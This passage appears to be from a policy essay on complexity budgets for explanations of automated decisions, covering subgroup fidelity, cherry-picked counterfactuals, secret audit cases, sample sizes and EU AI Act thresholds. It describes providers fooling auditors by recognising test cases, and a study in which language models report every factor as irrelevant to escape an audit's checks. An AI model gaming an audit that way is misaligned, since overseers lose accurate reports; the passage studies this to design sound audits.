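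The judges ordered that parties may never use cross-references to get past a word limit. That rule would be too strict for a layered document, which depends on links to the evidence. An overseer could instead let an annex hold data, test results and other support for statements in the main text, but no rule, exception or reason that the main text leaves out. If the main text says "subject to the exceptions in Annex C", for example, those exceptions belong in the main text and count towards the limit. This distinction is easier to apply than the one American environmental agencies have drawn between data and analysis for their appendices.

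### Accurate on average, wrong for one group

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that short explanations with high fidelity can make an unfair model look fair. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), warns against relying on fidelity alone and suggests that fidelity may be low for specific subgroups even when it is high overall.

Large differences in fidelity between groups can also arise without any dishonesty. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured them on four data sets, using two kinds of model and four common explanation methods. The largest were for a neural network that predicted whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. With LIME, fidelity for the worst-explained group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. With explanations of the whole model,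 the largest shortfall was 13.5 points. On data about intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, the shortfalls were about a point or less in most cases.

Tight budgets may make the problem worse. Explanations of single decisions had larger gaps between groups when they used fewer features. The pattern was less regular for explanations of the whole model, though small decision trees sometimes had larger gaps too.

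Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by giving more weight to cases that the explanation got wrong, or by balancing the groups in the data used to build it. Weighting helped on three of the four data sets but left some gaps, and balancing made little difference on most. The worst-explained group was not always the smallest, so an overseer who checks only minorities may miss it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a healthcare study in which explanations were less faithful for minority patients. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such patients in the training data.

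A report with a single fidelity figure is a warning sign. The overseer can address this by setting a fidelity floor that applies separately to each group it names and to rare cases that matter, such as refusals or very large loans. For a language model, the floor could apply to each language or to requests about weapons.

### Choosing the most flattering explanation

Even an accurate explanation may be one of many that the developer could have given. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it as a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest facts, so by his own rule he should have given her the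 second explanation, which changes only one.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch somebody like Bob, using American census data and a program that generates counterfactuals. The imaginary provider avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship, but claimed that its only preference was for fewer changes. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten people's explanations, but among the first 100 people, eight explanations broke the stated rule.

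The auditor's task is much harder without the seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any fact and the other avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer facts on average, so it looked better by that measure. Ordinary random variation can therefore hide the selection completely.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) lists other choices a provider can make: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for some methods, the data used for comparison. A bank may also have several models that are almost equally good. *X Hacking* (2024) compares picking a model for its explanations with "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a significant result. Researchers try to discourage p-hacking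 by registering their analysis in advance, and an overseer can ask providers to register their choices in the same way.

The clause should therefore let the overseer fix the method, settings, seeds and ranking rule before the bank generates any explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend common standards for whole sectors such as banking. They also point out that rerunning a provider's code shows only that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure, and that the provider may have tried and discarded others. Discarded attempts matter much less if the overseer chose the procedure. The bank could still adjust its model to look good under a known method, so the overseer should also control the test cases.

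### Keeping the test cases secret

Every fidelity test depends on answers from the developer's model. A bank that recognises the test could return the answers its summary predicts, which would make the summary appear 100% faithful. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that regulators can't rely on public data sets, because a company can easily fool an auditor who has no information the company lacks.

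*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

A company may need very few false answers to hide a difference in approval rates. In an audit of 400 cases, half from each of two groups, changing two answers hides one percentage point of the difference. If the auditor already knows the true answers to 20 of the cases and the company can't tell which, the paper's formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%, of catching at least one false answer. If the company had to change 40 answers, the chance would be 88%.

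Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the company answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor then looks up only some of the answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that stops the company from learning which ones. To be sure of passing, a dishonest company has to falsify far more answers, so the auditor is more likely to catch it. For loans, a simpler check is to compare the answers given during the audit with the decision letters the bank has already sent to real applicants.

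An auditor who checks the reasons behind single decisions can also create a bad incentive by concentrating on the factors that the developer calls important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, prove that this can reward a model for calling every factor irrelevant. In their set-up, a language model reports how much each factor influenced its answer. The auditor changes some factors several times, measures how often the answer changes, and deducts the squared difference between the report and the measurement. Because the measurement is noisy, even an honest report loses points when checked. A report that calls every factor irrelevant loses nothing because it attracts no checks.

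Reserving some checks for factors chosen at random fixes this, but the share may need to be fairly large. Suppose every factor changes the answer half the time. If the auditor tests each chosen factor three times, an honest report loses an average of 0.083 points per check and a report of zero loses 0.333. Honesty then scores better than complete silence only if more than a quarter of the checks are random. With 30 tests per factor, about 3% is enough. Zhang and colleagues found that five commercial language models switched between silence and honesty as predicted when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. This is weak evidence that models would hide factors unprompted, but a developer could do the same calculation.

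### A worked budget for a loan model

The bank's figures in this example are invented. The bank's neural network handled 10,000 applications last year, including 2,000 from minority applicants, and declined 600 of those 2,000. The overseer asks the bank for its best summary at each of three sizes. The reading time assumes that checking each pair of rules takes five minutes.

| Rules | Agreement on all applicants | Agreement on declined minority applicants | Declined minority applicants whom the rules would approve | Time to check all pairs |
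|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 78% | 132 | 30 minutes |
| 8 | 95% | 90% | 60 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 16 | 97% | 96% | 24 | 10 hours |

With a floor of 90% on average fidelity, four rules are enough. With the same floor for declined minority applicants, the bank needs eight.

The floor has to be set for a group this narrow. Suppose the four rules also refuse 12 of the 1,400 minority applicants whom the network approves. They would then be wrong about 144 of the 2,000 minority applicants, a fidelity of 92.8%, and would still pass a floor set for minority applicants as a whole.

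These errors also make the bank look fairer than it is. The network declines 30% of minority applicants. Suppose it declines 20% of everyone else. The four rules decline only 480 minority applicants, or 24%. If their errors about other applicants cancel out, they decline 20% of that group, so they show a gap of four percentage points when the real gap is ten. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the explanation's gap differs from the real one by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, with mistaken approvals and refusals counted in opposite directions. An overseer can compare the two gaps as a quick check, but errors within a group can cancel, so a correct gap doesn't prove that fidelity is high.

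How many cases does an auditor need to verify the floor? If the auditor has the records and the model, software can test all 600 declined minority applicants and no sampling is necessary. Sampling is useful when each case takes work, such as comparing the model's answer with the letter that the applicant received. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the American standards agency, derives the sample size for testing a proportion from the normal approximation. For a one-sided test, the formula is

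n ≥ [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here p₀ is the highest disagreement rate the floor allows, 0.10, and p₁ is a rate the auditor wants to catch, such as the four rules' 0.22. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, both z values are 1.645 and n is 96. The auditor fails the explanation if 15 or more of the 96 cases disagree. By exact calculation, the eight rules have a 5% chance of failing and the four rules have a 5% chance of passing.

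The 96 cases must all be declined minority applicants. A random sample of 96 from all 10,000 would include only about six of them, so the auditor would need to draw about 1,600 cases to get 96. Testing several groups also requires larger samples. If ten groups are each exactly at the floor, and each has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. Cutting the risk to 0.5% per group raises each group's sample from 96 to 147.

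This test gives the bank the benefit of the doubt. An explanation with a true fidelity of 88% would pass about four times in five. The overseer could instead require the bank to prove that its fidelity is above 90%. For the sixteen rules, the same formula gives a sample of 185 cases, and the bank passes if no more than 11 disagree. The sixteen rules would pass 93% of the time. The eight rules would almost always fail, and a larger sample wouldn't help, because no sample can prove that a fidelity of exactly 90% isn't slightly lower. Whether eight rules are enough therefore depends on who the overseer gives the benefit of the doubt.

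Auditors often use a simpler test that allows no exceptions. HUD OIG (2011), the internal watchdog of the American housing department, tells auditors to aim for 90%, 95% or 99% confidence that exceptions affect no more than 5–10% of cases, and to expect none in the sample. For 95% confidence and a 10% limit, a sample of 29 cases with no disagreements is enough. But the sixteen rules, which are wrong 4% of the time, would pass this test only 31% of the time. The test is better suited to payments, which should always be correct, than to summaries, which always contain some errors. For very small samples, NIST describes exact methods that don't depend on the normal approximation.

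An overseer who gave the bank the benefit of the doubt might write the budget like this:

> The bank must describe how its model decides in at most 8 rules. Each rule has one outcome and at most three conditions, joined by "and". If a term is on neither the application form nor the approved list, every condition in its definition counts toward the three. The rules must agree with the model on at least 90% of all applicants, and on at least 90% of the declined applicants in each group that the supervisor names. The supervisor may name groups before or after submission. An annex may contain evidence but no further rule, exception or reason. The supervisor chooses the test cases and keeps them secret. If the bank cannot meet these 90% requirements with 8 rules, it may ask to use up to 16, but must also submit its best 8.

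The words "before or after submission" matter because the supervisor may not think of newcomers until somebody complains. With those words included, the bank can't argue that it had to be accurate only about groups on the original list.

### Fixed numbers, exceptions and reviews

The last sentence of that budget makes the limit a presumption that the bank can rebut. The EU AI Act uses a number in the same way to decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 52* lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, but the developer must supply solid arguments when it notifies the European Commission, which then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

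A complexity budget should be a presumption that either side can challenge. If the limit is eight rules, a bank that wants sixteen would have to show why eight aren't enough, and an overseer could reject an eight-rule explanation that met every written requirement but still misled people, if it gave reasons. Arguing takes time, though, and favours firms with good lawyers. A fixed limit is cheaper to apply and harder to lobby against, so it makes sense where thousands of similar models need a similar explanation, but a presumption is safer for unusual models.

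Because applicants and auditors need different amounts of detail, the budget should have three tiers: a few sentences for the applicant, eight to sixteen rules for the person who signs off the model, and a technical file with no limit. The tiers must also agree. An overseer can check whether the applicant's letter and the auditor's rules give compatible reasons for a sample of the test cases.

Only the overseer should grant exceptions, and each one should be in writing and set a new limit. The senior officials who could approve extra pages for American environmental statements usually worked for the agency writing them. An auditor paid by the bank has a similar conflict of interest. The overseer should also publish how many exceptions it grants, since a limit that half of all banks can't meet is probably wrong.

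The full model should stay open to inspection, whatever the limit on the explanation. Hinns and colleagues compare three levels of access. Auditors who see only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking. Those with access to part of the procedure can make some checks, and those with access to all of it can rerun everything but still can't rule out hidden attempts. A bank can open its model to an auditor without publishing it or giving up trade secrets, by letting the auditor run the model on the bank's premises.

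A model cap can make false explanations easier to spot. In one of the paper's examples, earning more than 50,000 changes the decision in opposite directions for men and women. A linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each fact, can't produce that pattern. If a bank claims to use a linear model and its explanations show this pattern, the auditor knows something is wrong without seeing the model.

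The rule should also say when somebody will review the number. The American limit of 14,000 words lasted from 1998 until December 2016, when the courts cut it to 13,000, or 260 words for each of the original 50 pages. Roberts's *New Word Limits For Federal Appellate Briefs* reports that even this small cut caused consternation among appeal lawyers. Loosening a limit later is probably easier than tightening it, so a new budget should start tight, with exceptions available. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's threshold when technology makes this necessary. An overseer could promise a review every two years, and an earlier one if exceptions become common or a new method produces much shorter explanations. The rule should also limit how often firms can reopen a decision. When the Commission itself has designated a model, the developer must wait six months before asking it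 to reconsider, and must have new reasons.

### Publishing the loss curve instead of setting a cap

An overseer could avoid choosing a number by requiring developers to publish the whole loss curve. Developers would report the best explanation they can find at each of several sizes, with its fidelity overall and for each named group. The loan model's table shows three points on two such curves.

The argument for this is that any single cap throws away useful information. In the table, going from four rules to eight corrects 72 mistakes about declined minority applicants, and going from eight to sixteen corrects another 36 but takes nearly eight more hours to check. A supervisor with a tight schedule could stop at eight rules, while one investigating discrimination could use all sixteen. A bank also can't claim it had no room for its rule on newcomers if that rule appears in the next longer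 version. Theory predicts little about the shape of these curves, so publishing them for many models may be the only way to learn which limits are reasonable.

The most serious objection is that the developer draws the curve. A bank can report only the best explanations it has found, and it may not look very hard. A bank that opposes caps has a reason to submit poor short explanations, because they make its model look impossible to explain briefly. For small rule lists, software can sometimes prove that no better list exists. For a large network, the overseer would have to let independent researchers search for better explanations, which again requires access to the model.

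A curve also doesn't limit the length of the explanation. If it runs to 500 rules, the bank can point to rule 431 as proof that it disclosed its policy on newcomers. Somebody still has to cap how much the person signing off the model must read.

Publishing several explanations creates other difficulties. The best eight rules need not include any of the best four, so the versions may give different reasons for the same refusal, and the bank can quote whichever sounds best. An overseer could require each version to contain all the rules of the shorter one, though this would reduce fidelity somewhat. More versions also require more testing. Five sizes and ten groups, with 147 cases for each combination, require 7,350 comparisons, which is trivial for software but not for people who have to check letters by hand. Public explanations may also reveal trade secrets or help dishonest applicants,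 although the bank could publish the fidelity figures and give the rules only to the supervisor.

Finally, a curve has no pass mark. A bank could comply by publishing one even if it showed that every explanation short enough to read is wrong for a fifth of declined minority applicants. The curve seems more useful as evidence for setting a cap than as a substitute for one. The supervisor could require explanations at three or four fixed sizes, use them to choose the limit for the person who signs off, and keep collecting them so that the next review has better evidence than a guess like 280 words a page.
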